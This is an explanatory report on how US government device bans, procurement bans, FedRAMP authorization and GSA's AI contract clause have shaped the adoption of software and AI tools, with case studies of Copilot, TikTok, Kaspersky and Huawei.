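# How government bans and authorization regimes for software have shaped AI tool adoption

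## What powers does a government have over the software its own staff use?

Like any large employer, a government decides which software its staff may use at work, but it does so through laws, security approvals and purchasing rules. On March 29, 2024, the US House of Representatives blocked Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, on all its Windows computers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Copilot Use Banned in House Amid AI Data Concerns* (2024). Catherine Szpindor, the House's Chief Administrative Officer, called the product "unauthorized for House use" in guidance that Axios obtained and reported in *Scoop*. The House's cybersecurity office feared Copilot would leak House data to cloud services the House had not approved. The block covered only the commercial version, and Szpindor's office said it would evaluate Microsoft's planned government version when it was released.

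A government has five main ways to control the software its staff use: a device ban, a procurement ban, an authorization, an allowlist and a contract condition. Their reach grows in that order, from one app on the government's own hardware to the way a vendor builds and runs its product. Governments combine them. For example, the House banned Copilot from its devices because the tool lacked an authorization.

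### The five instruments

A device ban forbids an app on government-owned phones and computers but leaves private use alone. The best-known US case is TikTok, then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Congress passed the No TikTok on Government Devices Act in December 2022 and left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. OMB's *"No TikTok on Government Devices" Implementation Guidance* (Young, 2023) gave agencies 30 days to find the app, remove it and block traffic to it. The ban covered executive agencies and equipment that contractors used because a federal contract required it, but not equipment that contractors acquired incidentally. Agency heads could grant exceptions for national security, law enforcement and security research, for up to a year at a time and never for a whole agency. The ban did not cover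 private phones. Similarly, when the House blocked Microsoft Copilot on its devices, staff could still open it on their own phones and laptops, according to Engadget's *Microsoft Copilot has reportedly been blocked on all Congress-owned devices*.

A device ban can end without the law behind it being repealed. In January 2026, a new joint venture with mostly American investors took over TikTok's US app, and ByteDance kept 19.9 percent of the venture. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) that the Act no longer covered the app. The director of OMB, Vought (2026), then withdrew OMB's guidance on the Act in *Rescission of M-23-13*, but the Act is still law.

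A procurement ban forbids government bodies, and sometimes their contractors, from buying or using a named product or a named supplier's products. Congress has imposed several by statute. *FAR Overhaul*, a rewritten part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (the executive branch's purchasing rulebook), lists bans on ByteDance's apps, products from the Russian security company Kaspersky, certain foreign-made drones, and telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Officials can also exclude a product by order, without a new statute. The Secretary of Homeland Security may issue such an order for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military and most national security systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. These orders are based on "supply chain risk", the risk that somebody could sabotage a product, extract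 data through it or otherwise manipulate it to spy on or disrupt the systems that use it. A finding that a supplier's product poses this risk is called a supply chain risk designation.

The wording of a procurement ban determines how much of a contractor's business it affects. Section 889 of the defence authorization act for 2019, the Huawei and ZTE ban, has barred agencies since August 2019 from buying systems that depend on the listed equipment. Since August 2020 it has also barred them from signing contracts with companies that depend on that equipment. The standard contract clause, *Prohibition on Contracting for Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment* (2021), applies this second rule even where the company's use has nothing to do with federal work. A firm that sells boots to the army could therefore lose the contract over Huawei network equipment in a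 warehouse that never handles army orders.

The clause requires the main contractor to include its first half, but not its second, in subcontracts (lawyers call this flowdown). To find the equipment, a contractor has to search only the information it already possesses and doesn't need to commission an audit. A draft rule of June 2026 would keep this limited search requirement and extend it to the other bans. *Proposed FAR Part 40 Rule* (Cassidy, Fein and colleagues, 2026) explains that the draft also separates bans that apply only to work on a federal contract from bans that apply regardless of any connection to one.

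The Kaspersky and Huawei bans last until Congress changes the law. Waivers are the usual way around a procurement ban. To get relief from an exclusion order, an agency must apply in writing to the official who issued it, give a compelling justification, and describe any steps it will take to reduce the risk.

Both sorts of ban allow any product that has not been named, whereas authorization requires an official to decide formally that a product is secure enough for government use before staff may use it. Authorization rests on a duty in the U.S. Code, which makes each agency head responsible for protecting the agency's information in proportion to the harm a breach would do. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Cybersecurity*, each civilian agency does the daily security work itself, while OMB handles strategy, the Department of Homeland Security gives operational support,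 and the National Institute of Standards and Technology writes the standards.

The authorization process starts when an agency wants to use a product. For cloud services, a federal programme called FedRAMP assesses a service's security once so that many agencies can reuse the result. The agency's decision primarily binds its own staff, but it can also bind contractors. The June 2026 draft rule would require contractors that put certain sensitive, unclassified government information into a cloud service to use one that meets FedRAMP's Moderate standard, the middle of three levels. An authorization ends when the responsible official withdraws it, for instance because the product has changed or a breach has made the risk look larger.

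An allowlist forbids every tool that is not on it, including products that nobody in government has examined. A tool can have a security authorization and still be missing from an office's list. The House took this approach to AI in a policy that came into force on August 28, 2024. The Chief Administrative Officer assesses each tool, and the Committee on House Administration approves it for defined uses, ExecutiveGov reported. Any member of staff may propose a tool, according to the committee. Each approval covers only the defined uses and lasts until the committee withdraws it. Because AI companies release new products every few weeks, a list of banned products will always miss the newest ones. An allowlist blocks them by default, but it also keeps staff from using many tools that would have done no harm.

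A government can use contract conditions to specify how a vendor must configure a model, what the vendor must disclose about it, and who may test it. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the federal government, put such a clause into effect on October 19, 2026, for products built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its own purchasing regulations that needs no formal rulemaking and lasts until GSA rescinds it or makes it a permanent rule. Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts.

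The General Services Administration (GSA) clause on AI applies when the government buys an AI product. It normally doesn't cover contractors that use AI only inside their own business, and it covers subcontractors only if they handle government data. The government may suspend use of the model at any time. AI companies also limit what customers may do with their models, through terms known as usage restrictions. If a vendor's terms of service conflict with the GSA clause, the clause prevails, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

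### Why a legislature runs its own system

OMB could not have ordered the House to remove or keep Copilot. Its TikTok guidance bound only "executive agencies". Congress sometimes states this limit explicitly. For example, a provision on agencies' spending plans, reprinted in the U.S. Code (2022) among the notes to the information security law, excludes the legislative and judicial branches.

The reason is the separation of powers. The Constitution lets each chamber of Congress make the rules for its own proceedings, and Congress oversees the agencies that OMB directs. If an executive office could choose the software congressional staff use to write and store their work, it would have power over the people who investigate it. The work is also sensitive. *Generative AI Use Policy*, a template for congressional offices, includes unpublished draft bills and confidential committee material among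 the information staff must protect.

Each chamber therefore has its own approver. The template directs House staff to guidance from House Information Resources, the chamber's technology office, and Senate staff to guidance from the Sergeant at Arms. In July 2024 the Committee on House Administration (2024) described how it was applying the House's AI principles to technology approvals and working with other legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress, on their use of AI.

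Congress is legally separate from the executive branch, but it buys from the same software market. When the House blocked Copilot, Microsoft replied that it planned versions of its AI tools to meet "federal government security and compliance requirements", most of which are set by the executive branch. The House can refuse software the executive has approved, but a vendor is likely to build its government product for the executive because it is the larger customer.

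### Buyer and regulator

A government uses all five instruments as an employer and buyer, so they bind its own staff and the companies that choose to sell to it. A company that rejects the terms loses only the government's business. When a government acts as a regulator, its rules bind everyone in its jurisdiction, including companies that don't sell to it.

The 2022 Act required federal agencies to remove TikTok from their devices, but it did not require any change in the app's ownership. A second law, in 2024, made it unlawful for any company to distribute, maintain or update the app in the United States unless ByteDance gave up control of it. ByteDance reduced its holding to a minority stake to satisfy the 2024 law.

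The sale then ended the device ban too, though the legal basis for this is open to dispute. Lawyers at the Office of Legal Counsel argued that "owned by ByteDance" in the 2022 Act must mean a controlling stake, partly because the 2024 law allows foreign stakes below 20 percent and Congress was addressing the same problem in both laws. They conceded that the 2022 Act has no exception for a sale, and that comparing the two laws could, by itself, support either reading. They relied on a letter from the joint venture's own general counsel to describe the new safeguards. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* replied that the current app is plainly a successor to the old one, since users never had to download anything new, and that ByteDance still owns a significant part of it. The Act's wording gives that objection some support, but the opinion settles the matter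 within the executive branch for now.

A government's roles as buyer and regulator can overlap. The second half of Section 889 governs a contractor's whole business, so for a company that depends on federal sales it works much like a regulation. A government can also act faster as a buyer. GSA took two rounds of public comment on drafts of its AI clause, but it didn't need a vote in Congress or a finished rulemaking to put the clause into contracts.

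### Aims and tests

Governments use these instruments for at least five purposes: to keep data from leaking, to keep out foreign influence, to get reliable products, to impose political conditions on suppliers, and to make AI models behave safely. One rule often serves several purposes, and it can achieve one without achieving the others. The Washington Examiner's *White House lifts TikTok ban on government devices after ownership shift* reports officials' concerns that ByteDance might hand user data to the Chinese authorities or use the app to promote narratives that favour the Chinese government. The company and Beijing rejected both concerns. Taking the app off government phones protects the data on those phones but does almost nothing about the narratives, which reach the public on private phones.

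The GSA clause mixes aims more thoroughly. For reliability, vendors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that their models give accurate answers and indicate uncertainty. They have seven days to report any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails. The government also reserves the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", which is a political condition, although GSA dropped most of the stronger language on ideology from its drafts. A model could pass the ideology test even if its guardrails were weak or government data was stored carelessly.

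Bans and approval schemes have such different aims that a single verdict on whether they "worked" would mean little, but three tests apply to all of them.

An order to remove an app is poor evidence that staff stopped using it. In December 2023, more than eight months after OMB's deadline for removing TikTok, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration reported in *The Internal Revenue Service Is Not Fully Complying* (2023) that the tax agency was not fully complying with the ban. Even full compliance would have covered only the devices within the rule, and an agency's count does not include staff who switch to a personal phone.

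The second test is whether the vendor changed its product. Microsoft's promise of a government Copilot and TikTok's new ownership both count, but restrictions on government staff use may not have caused either. Microsoft had other government customers with strict requirements, and TikTok was facing a nationwide ban.

The third test, whether the risk fell, is the hardest to apply because an agency can count the phones from which it removed an app but not the leaks this prevented. Success on the other two tests is weak evidence that the risk fell, because staff may have switched to another product with the same flaw, and a vendor may have fixed something other than the fault that worried the government.

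## What did the bans on Kaspersky, Huawei and TikTok achieve?

In 2017, the US government banned its agencies from using software made by Kaspersky Lab, an antivirus company based in Moscow. There is better evidence about the effects of this ban than about those on Huawei and TikTok, because antivirus software regularly contacts its maker's servers for updates, and outside researchers can observe those connections to see who still runs it.

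### Kaspersky on federal computers

Antivirus software needs deep access to a computer to read files, send suspicious ones to the vendor for analysis and install whatever updates the vendor sends. US officials feared that the Russian government could use Kaspersky's access to spy. In November 2017, Jeanette Manfra, then an assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence. She also said that Russian law allowed the intelligence agencies to demand the company's help and to intercept data crossing Russian networks. These concerns would apply even if Kaspersky had never done anything wrong.

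On September 13, 2017, the Department of Homeland Security's *BOD 17-01* (a "binding operational directive", which agencies must obey) ordered civilian agencies to remove Kaspersky software. Agencies had 30 days to search their systems and report what they found, 60 days to submit a removal plan, and 90 days to start carrying it out, with progress reports every 30 days after that until the software was gone. The order did not cover national security systems or Kaspersky code embedded in other companies' products. Many security-focused departments, including Defense and Homeland Security itself, had removed Kaspersky from their networks years earlier, according to Nextgov's *Government Has Completed Phase Two of Kaspersky Ban* (2017). Lawmakers criticised the long delay before anyone warned the rest of the government.

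Congress then passed a broader ban in section 1634 of the defence authorization act for 2018. From October 1, 2018, it barred every part of the federal government from using anything that Kaspersky had developed or provided "in whole or in part", including code embedded in other products.

By mid-November 2017, 96 of 102 agencies had reported to the department, and 15 percent had found the software, according to Nextgov's *DHS finds Kaspersky software at 15 percent of agencies* (2017). The other six were very small agencies without the staff or tools to search. Manfra said that in most cases Kaspersky had come pre-installed on computers that agencies bought in bulk, and nobody had deliberately bought it. NASA told the House committee that it had found a few such computers since 2013 and removed the software each time. In July 2017 it also took Kaspersky out of the purchasing catalogue it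 runs for other agencies, and added filters to stop vendors from listing it again.

The Department of Homeland Security said that by April 2018 every agency had confirmed that it either had no Kaspersky software or had acted to remove it. However, Brewster (2019) reported in *Kaspersky Software Lingers On Sensitive Government Systems 2 Years After U.S. Ban* that the security company Expanse had looked for traffic between customers' networks and Kaspersky's servers and found it on two military networks, eight other government networks and the networks of 14 defence contractors.

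Both accounts could be accurate. Expanse's researchers thought most of the Kaspersky software they detected was embedded in other products, such as security appliances from trusted American suppliers. The 2017 directive had told agencies to look only for Kaspersky-branded products, so an agency could have honestly reported finding none. But by 2019 the statute was in force, and embedded Kaspersky code on a government network would have violated it. Expanse sells network monitoring, so it had a commercial interest in finding the problem. Still, a December 2020 report by the Government Accountability Office is a reason to take Expanse's result seriously. It found that none of 23 large civilian agencies had fully put in place seven basic practices for managing supply chain risk, and 14 had put none in place. An agency that doesn't know what is inside the products it buys can't reliably certify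 that they contain no Kaspersky code.

Removal was probably cheap for the government, since few agencies had the software. Agencies' plans under the directive were supposed to list the costs of licences, maintenance and replacements. Kaspersky lost more. It reported that its North American sales fell by 25 percent in 2018, although its worldwide revenue rose by 4 percent to $726 million. The federal ban can't explain all of that fall, because the FBI had been warning large energy and financial companies about Kaspersky for at least two years. Other businesses did react to the ban, including Twitter, which stopped accepting Kaspersky's advertisements (Gray, 2018, *Twitter Bans Ads from Russian Computer Security Company Kaspersky Lab*).

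### The evidence of harm

Most of the public evidence that Kaspersky's software had harmed the United States concerns one episode. In October 2017, newspapers reported that the Russian government had obtained hacking tools from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency. An NSA employee had taken the tools home and kept them on a computer running Kaspersky antivirus software. *Israel tipped off the NSA* (Los Angeles Times, 2017) cited anonymous sources who said that Israeli spies had broken into Kaspersky's network, seen the tools there and told the NSA.

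Kaspersky admitted part of this. In Reuters' *Kaspersky Lab Admits It Obtained a Suspected NSA Hacking Code* (2017), the company said that in 2014 its software had flagged a file on an American's computer as malicious and copied it. An analyst found that the file contained the source code of a secret hacking tool, and the chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, ordered the company's copy deleted. The company said no outsider had seen the code and suggested that someone else could have stolen the tools through a back door (a hidden way in) that it later detected on the same computer.

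Kaspersky's software copied NSA code, but the public evidence does not show how Russia got it. Some security analysts thought Russian spies had exploited a flaw in the software, while others thought the spies could have intercepted the data as it crossed Russian networks. In a classified assessment that the Los Angeles Times also described, US intelligence analysts concluded that Russia's security service, the FSB, had "probable access" to Kaspersky's customer databases and source code. Manfra told Congress that her department had no "conclusive evidence" that government networks had been breached.

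The directive would not have prevented this episode, because it applied to federal systems and the NSA employee was using his own computer at home. The Defense Department's licences for two rival antivirus products were better suited to that risk, because they let its personnel install the software on their home computers.

### The court challenge

Kaspersky sued over both the directive and the statute and lost. It mainly argued that section 1634 was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person or company without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. The government conceded that the law singled out Kaspersky, so the case depended on whether the ban was a punishment.

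A federal appeals court ruled in November 2018 that the Kaspersky ban was not a punishment. The most important test was whether the burden on the company was so out of proportion to the law's stated purpose that the purpose looked like a pretext. In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, Judge Tatel (2018) called the ban "prophylactic, not punitive" and wrote that Congress did not have to wait for a threat to cause provable harm.

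Kaspersky had proposed milder alternatives, including an expiry date, a condition that it leave Russia, and debarment, the ordinary procedure for excluding a contractor. Tatel rejected each one because it would either protect federal computers less well or spare the company very little. Debarment, for example, blocks future contracts but does not require agencies to remove software they already have. The court did not decide whether the directive was lawful. It dismissed that challenge because the statute was broader, so striking down the directive would not have helped the company.

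Tatel stressed that the government had stopped only its own use of Kaspersky's products and that everyone else could still buy them, which remained true for less than six years.

### Kaspersky's concessions and the 2024 ban

Within weeks of the directive, Kaspersky announced a programme to win back trust, promising to let outsiders inspect its source code. In November 2018 it announced that it would move customers' data out of Russia. Kaspersky (2020) declared the move complete two years later, with suspicious files from users in Europe, the United States, Canada and much of Asia going to two data centres in Zurich. The company also opened "transparency centres", of which it now lists 13, where governments and business customers can review its code and updates and check that the published product matches the code. It refuses entry to any intelligence or law enforcement agency with a mandate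 or capability for offensive hacking, which would presumably keep out the NSA. An independent accounting firm regularly audits how the company builds its virus databases, and Kaspersky provides the full reports on request.

None of this satisfied the US government. In August 2021 the Justice Department asked the Commerce Department to review Kaspersky's sales to Americans, under rules that let Commerce block technology transactions with companies controlled by a "foreign adversary". The review took nearly three years. The *Final Determination* (2024) from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security explained why the company's proposals were not enough.

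The bureau's central point was that Russia had jurisdiction over Kaspersky, which did not dispute that it had to comply with requests from the FSB. Kaspersky offered to change its American operations and staffing, but employees in Russia and elsewhere would still have had access to the systems behind the product. It said its staff in Russia could see only data that did not identify individuals. The bureau replied that managers could change this internal policy at will, and that engineers could get around it by writing a weakness into the code. The software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so a malicious update could read or alter almost anything on the machine.

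The bureau acknowledged that North American users' data was stored on Swiss servers, but the data's location did not determine who could access it. The bureau was judging whether the Russian government could use the product against the United States, and it said the quality of the antivirus protection was irrelevant to that question. This standard was very hard for Kaspersky to meet. The bureau noted that none of the technical fixes would be "completely effective", and no vendor could promise complete effectiveness while a hostile government had power over its engineers.

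The ban that followed covered the whole US market. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024) announced it on June 20, 2024. Kaspersky could no longer sell antivirus or security software to Americans and had to stop sending updates by September 29. Customers who kept using the software faced no penalty. SecurityWeek reported that Kaspersky began closing its US business in July, laying off fewer than 50 people.

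### Did people stop using it?

Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' cybersecurity, tracked connections to Kaspersky's update servers before and after the 2024 ban. Umbelino and Olcott's *The Aftermath of the Kaspersky Ban* reports that the number of organisations connecting worldwide fell from nearly 22,000 in April 2024 to about 8,000 at the end of November. In the United States, 58 percent of the organisations that had used the software in the spring appeared to have stopped. More than 1,000 were still connecting, including 19 government agencies, though Bitsight did not say whether these were federal, state or local.

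Use fell more steeply in some other countries. In Germany, where the government had only warned against the software, it fell by 69 percent. It also fell faster in Britain and Italy, which had restricted the software only in government. The German warning dates from March 2022, so it can't by itself explain a fall that began two years later, and the data don't support the conclusion that a warning works better than a ban. The US announcement is a more likely cause, because a multinational company that must drop a product in one country may well drop it everywhere. Bitsight had no group of countries unaffected by the US announcement, so its figures can't separate the effect of the ban from whatever else was hurting Kaspersky in 2024.

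The counts have other weaknesses. Some of the connections may have come from researchers studying Kaspersky's servers. Conversely, some American customers stopped using Kaspersky without deciding to, because the company used an automatic update to replace its product on their computers with another product, UltraAV. Security specialists objected that the update demonstrated the kind of access the government was worried about.

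Organisations that kept using Kaspersky may have ended up less safe, because antivirus software that no longer receives updates misses new viruses while keeping its deep access to the machine. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned customers about the gap in protection but let them decide whether to keep using the software.

### Huawei and ZTE

The government's case against the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE was also about foreign jurisdiction, but their equipment was much harder to remove than antivirus software, which can be uninstalled in an afternoon. Mobile networks run on antennas, radios and switches that carriers expect to use for years.

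Section 889, the Huawei and ZTE ban, governs what agencies buy in Part A and what their contractors use in Part B. It also covers certain equipment from three other Chinese companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. Brewster reported that the security company Forescout had counted 1,162 Hikvision devices and 822 Dahua systems on government networks a month before Part A took effect. Part A forbids new purchases and contract renewals, but agencies could keep cameras they had already installed, so compliance is a poor guide to how much of the equipment remains.

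Even the purchasing rule was not fully enforced. In July 2023, the General Services Administration's inspector general found that contractors were still offering prohibited telecommunications equipment through the agency's main catalogue for federal buyers. The agency had relied too heavily on contractors' own statements that they complied.

Part B cost far more, because contractors had to search their own businesses. When officials issued the rule in July 2020, they estimated it would cost companies more than $10 billion in the first year and more than $2 billion in each later year. Much of the searching presumably found nothing. No comparable estimate of the benefit exists, and one would be hard to make.

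Congress allowed waivers. The head of an agency could give a contractor one waiver, lasting until August 2022 at the latest, if the contractor disclosed where it used the equipment and presented a plan to phase it out. The Director of National Intelligence could grant longer ones. In August 2020 the Defense Department obtained a short waiver from the Director for low-risk purchases such as food and clothing. The US Agency for International Development also got one, since its partners work in countries where Huawei supplies much of the phone network. These waivers suggest that Part B went further than the security problem required, since a food supplier's router, for example, is not an obvious way into a military network.

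A March 2020 law required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to reimburse smaller phone carriers for removing and replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment. Many of these carriers served rural areas and had bought the equipment because it was cheap. Their approved costs came to about $4.98 billion, but Congress provided only $1.9 billion, so in 2022 the FCC could offer them only about 40 cents on the dollar.

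The carriers had to remove equipment that still worked but didn't have enough money to replace it, and the FCC's chair warned Congress that some might shut down parts of their networks. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion, to be repaid from an auction of radio frequencies. Much of the equipment that Congress considered a security threat had stayed in service during the more than four years since the law ordering the programme.

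Huawei challenged Section 889 as a bill of attainder, the same argument Kaspersky had made against its own ban, and a federal judge in Texas dismissed the case in February 2020. Huawei had already opened its code to inspection in Britain, where it paid for a centre where security-cleared staff examined its products. In 2019, after years of inspection, the centre's oversight board reported serious defects in Huawei's software engineering and said it could give only limited assurance about the risk. British officials did not think the Chinese state had planted the defects.

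### TikTok

The ban on TikTok on government devices was narrower than the Kaspersky and Huawei bans. Agencies had 30 days from February 27, 2023 to remove the app, which was easy to find because phone management software can list and delete apps. Even so, the Treasury's inspector general found the IRS out of compliance months later. The ban caused little direct disruption, since almost nobody needs TikTok to do government work.

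The ban did not visibly reduce use outside government. TikTok reported 150 million monthly US users in March 2023 and 170 million in early 2024. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults who used the app rose from 33 percent in 2023 to 37 percent in 2025. Use might have grown faster without the ban, but any deterrent effect was too small to show in these figures. This is unsurprising, because the ban concerned government data and gave ordinary users no practical reason to leave.

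In December 2022, ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, admitted that employees had improperly obtained American journalists' data while trying to find the source of leaks. This showed that the parent company's staff could access US users' data, but not that the Chinese government had accessed it.

TikTok's main answer was Project Texas, a plan to store American users' data with Oracle, put it under a separate American subsidiary and let Oracle inspect the app's code. TikTok said it had spent more than $2 billion on this. The plan closely resembled Kaspersky's and failed for much the same reason. ByteDance engineers in China would still have written and maintained important parts of the software, including the system that recommends videos. US officials doubted that anyone could check the source code properly, because it ran to about two billion lines.

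In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok's US app unless ByteDance gave up control of it by January 19, 2025. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline, and TikTok went offline for less than a day. President Trump then kept postponing enforcement until the joint venture took over in January 2026. The change of ownership also ended the ban on federal devices, so federal staff may now have the app on their work phones if their agency allows it.

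### Do government bans grow into market bans?

The Kaspersky and TikTok cases suggest a pattern in which a government removes a product from its own devices and later moves against it in the whole market. The gap between the two steps was nearly seven years for Kaspersky and about 16 months for TikTok. The market restrictions on Huawei were only partial. In November 2022 the FCC stopped approving new Huawei and ZTE equipment for sale in the United States, but customers could keep the equipment they already had.

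In other cases, restrictions on government use often did not lead to a wider ban. Canada, Italy and Britain restricted Kaspersky in government without banning it for everyone, as Umbelino and Olcott note. Britain removed TikTok from ministers' and officials' work phones in March 2023 but left the public free to use it. More than 30 US states banned TikTok on state devices, but only Montana passed a law to ban it for everyone, and a federal judge blocked that law before it took effect. The House's block on Microsoft Copilot did not lead to a wider ban either.

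Whether a ban on government devices leads to a wider ban seems to depend more on the reason for the first ban than on the ban itself. The House objected to where Copilot sent its data, and Microsoft could fix that in a government version. The objection to Kaspersky and TikTok was that a foreign government had power over the people who wrote the software. If that is a danger on a government laptop, it is also a danger at a bank or a power company, so officials who accept the argument have a reason to ban the software outside government too. They still need a separate legal power to do so, and in both cases they had to find or create one. The two market bans therefore look more like second decisions based on the same worry than extensions of the device bans.

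### How the three cases compare

The first test is whether staff stopped using the product. TikTok was the easiest case because an agency can see which apps are on the phones it manages. Kaspersky's branded products also mostly disappeared from federal systems. The bans failed where the product was built into another product or where nobody checked a supplier's assurances. ITPro's *What does the Kaspersky ban mean for businesses?* reports that Bitsight still saw signs of Kaspersky at several federal agencies around the time of the 2024 ban, seven years after the directive.

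All three vendors offered to let outsiders inspect their code, and Kaspersky and TikTok also moved data at considerable expense. These were real changes, but none removed the home government's power over the vendor's engineers. Only ByteDance, TikTok's owner, gave up control, and it did so under threat of losing the entire US market. Losing federal customers had not made ByteDance sell, but the federal government was never an important customer for TikTok.

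It is harder to say whether the bans reduced risk. Removing Kaspersky closed off one possible route into federal computers, though officials never showed publicly that anyone had used it, and the best-documented loss happened on a home computer. The TikTok device ban protected data on work phones, but employees could still keep the app on their personal phones. The carrier programme probably reduced risk the most for each item removed, because a dismantled Huawei antenna can't be used for spying. However, Congress left the carriers in that programme $3.08 billion short.

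## How does FedRAMP approve cloud services, and has it made them safer?

FedRAMP applies to every supplier of cloud services, unlike the bans on Kaspersky, Huawei and TikTok. Agencies are supposed to use only cloud services that have passed its security assessment. These services run in the supplier's data centres and are used over the internet. In 2010 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) began telling agencies to move to cloud services where they could, and in 2011 it set up FedRAMP to check the services' security. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the programme.

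### One service through the classic process

A company that wants to sell a federal department an online system for managing case files can use the classic process, called Rev5 after the fifth revision of the government's catalogue of security controls. *Cloud Security* (2024), an audit by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the steps.

The company first rates its service by how much harm a leak, a corrupted file or an outage would do. The service is Low impact if the harm would be limited, Moderate if it would be serious, and High if it would be severe or catastrophic. Law enforcement, emergency, financial and health systems are usually High. About three-quarters of the authorizations that large agencies were using in April 2023 were Moderate.

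The impact level determines which security controls the company must have. These are specific safeguards, such as rules for who can log in and what events the system records. The company describes in a security plan how it meets them.

A cloud service also needs a sponsor, an agency that wants the product enough to take it through the process. Companies told GAO that sponsors were hard to find, and agencies complained that companies were unprepared. Companies used to have a second route through the Joint Authorization Board, made up of the chief information officers of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and GSA. The board picked the services it thought most useful to the whole government, and most companies could not count on being chosen.

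The company then hires a FedRAMP-accredited firm to test the service and write a report, and draws up a schedule for fixing the weaknesses. The sponsoring department reviews these documents. If it accepts the remaining risk, it issues an authority to operate, its own formal decision to use the service.

FedRAMP's central office reviews the package only after that. It may ask for more fixes before it lists the service as authorized on its public Marketplace. Other agencies can reuse the package, but each must still issue its own authority to operate.

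After approval, a service enters continuous monitoring, in which the company keeps looking for new weaknesses and reports security incidents, and an assessor returns periodically. Monitoring was a weak part of the programme for years, and in a December 2019 audit, GAO called FedRAMP's process for monitoring the controls "limited".

### Time, cost and numbers

In a review of its own record, FedRAMP (2025) reported that final authorizations were taking more than a year, and sometimes nearly two, in October 2024. By July 2025, the typical review took less than five weeks (FedRAMP, 2025). That figure covers only the central office's queue, which a company joins after it has prepared its service, found a sponsor and passed the assessment.

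No reliable figure exists for the cost of a FedRAMP authorization. GAO asked 13 cloud companies, and the eight that gave figures estimated between $300,000 and $3.7 million per service. Agencies' estimates for sponsoring a service mostly fell between $69,000 and $400,000, though the Labor Department did not track its costs. These numbers are hard to compare because each organisation counted different things. One company's $367,000 covered only the assessor's fee, while a small business's $3 million included staff, contractors and rebuilding its infrastructure.

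OMB created FedRAMP partly to save money, but GAO concluded that without consistent data, OMB could not tell whether costs were falling. David Hinchman, who led the audit, said in MeriTalk's *GAO's Hinchman FedRAMP Needs Authorization Cost Estimates* that a missing cost estimate could also be a "huge" obstacle when a department asked its finance chief to fund a cloud product.

FedRAMP had authorized 300 services by April 2023. It approved 49 in fiscal 2024, a GSA spokesperson told FedScoop, and 144 in fiscal 2025, according to FedRAMP's timeline. The first version of FedRAMP 20x, its faster process, accounted for only 12 approvals in that period, so most of the increase came from clearing the old queue more quickly.

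Reuse has grown too. The 24 largest agencies held 390 authorizations in June 2017, 926 in July 2019 and 1,478 in April 2023. The 2023 total is about five per authorized service, which is decent evidence that the programme spares agencies some repeated work.

For its first 11 years, FedRAMP operated under an OMB policy. Congress wrote it into law in the FedRAMP Authorization Act of December 2022, which created an advisory committee with members from industry and a new board to replace the Joint Authorization Board. The Act also required OMB to issue new guidance, and OMB's July 2024 memorandum called for more automation, more routes to approval and a much larger Marketplace.

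### What auditors found

Agencies have never fully followed the rule that they use only authorized cloud services. GCN (2019) reported that GAO's 2019 audit found 247 cloud services in use without authorization, at least 90 of them at one agency. Some agencies said they could not find an authorized product that met their needs.

GAO reported in its 2024 audit that nine large agencies, including GSA, which runs FedRAMP, were still using unauthorized services in late 2022. Another 14 said they used only authorized services, but OMB was not making sure that agencies' reports were complete or accurate, so the number using unauthorized services could be higher. An agency may have carefully examined an unauthorized service itself, so the service is not necessarily insecure, but other agencies cannot check that work through FedRAMP.

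The evidence that FedRAMP makes services safer is weaker than the evidence on compliance. Almost half of the 24 agencies in the 2019 audit said the programme had improved the security of their data, but this was the opinion of officials who had put effort into the programme. The companies' own accounts in the 2024 audit are more persuasive, because some had to pay for infrastructure upgrades to meet the requirements, which shows that the process does change products. Finding out whether those changes prevented break-ins would require comparing breach rates at similar services with and without authorization.

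### Microsoft's government cloud

The best-documented test of FedRAMP's judgement is Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a version of Microsoft's office software, including email and Teams, for sensitive government data. FedRAMP authorized GCC High in December 2024 although its reviewers could not determine how secure the product was. ProPublica revealed this in March 2026 after obtaining internal documents and interviewing seven current and former officials and contractors.

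The Justice Department sponsored Microsoft's GCC High, issued its own authorization in early 2020, and soon deployed the product across the department. FedRAMP received the package that April and asked for diagrams showing how data moved through each service and where Microsoft encrypted it. Without them, reviewers could not confirm that data stayed encrypted as it passed between servers. Microsoft said the request was too difficult, so the reviewers asked it to start with just its email platform, Exchange Online. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that omitted where along the route encryption began and ended. Former reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely provided this kind of detail.

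Microsoft paid its assessors, as FedRAMP's rules require every company to do. According to a former reviewer, two firms, Coalfire and then Kratos, privately told FedRAMP in 2020 that they could not get the information they needed. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to raise such concerns confidentially because it knew they might not want to include them in a report that a client had paid for. A private channel exposes some problems, but it may also keep them out of the official report that other agencies rely on. FedRAMP later put Kratos under a corrective plan for not pressing Microsoft hard enough.

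Kratos stood by its assessment, disagreed with the corrective plan and said it would never approve a product it could not fully vet. GSA told ProPublica that the payment arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards. It also said that assessors should record problems as formal findings.

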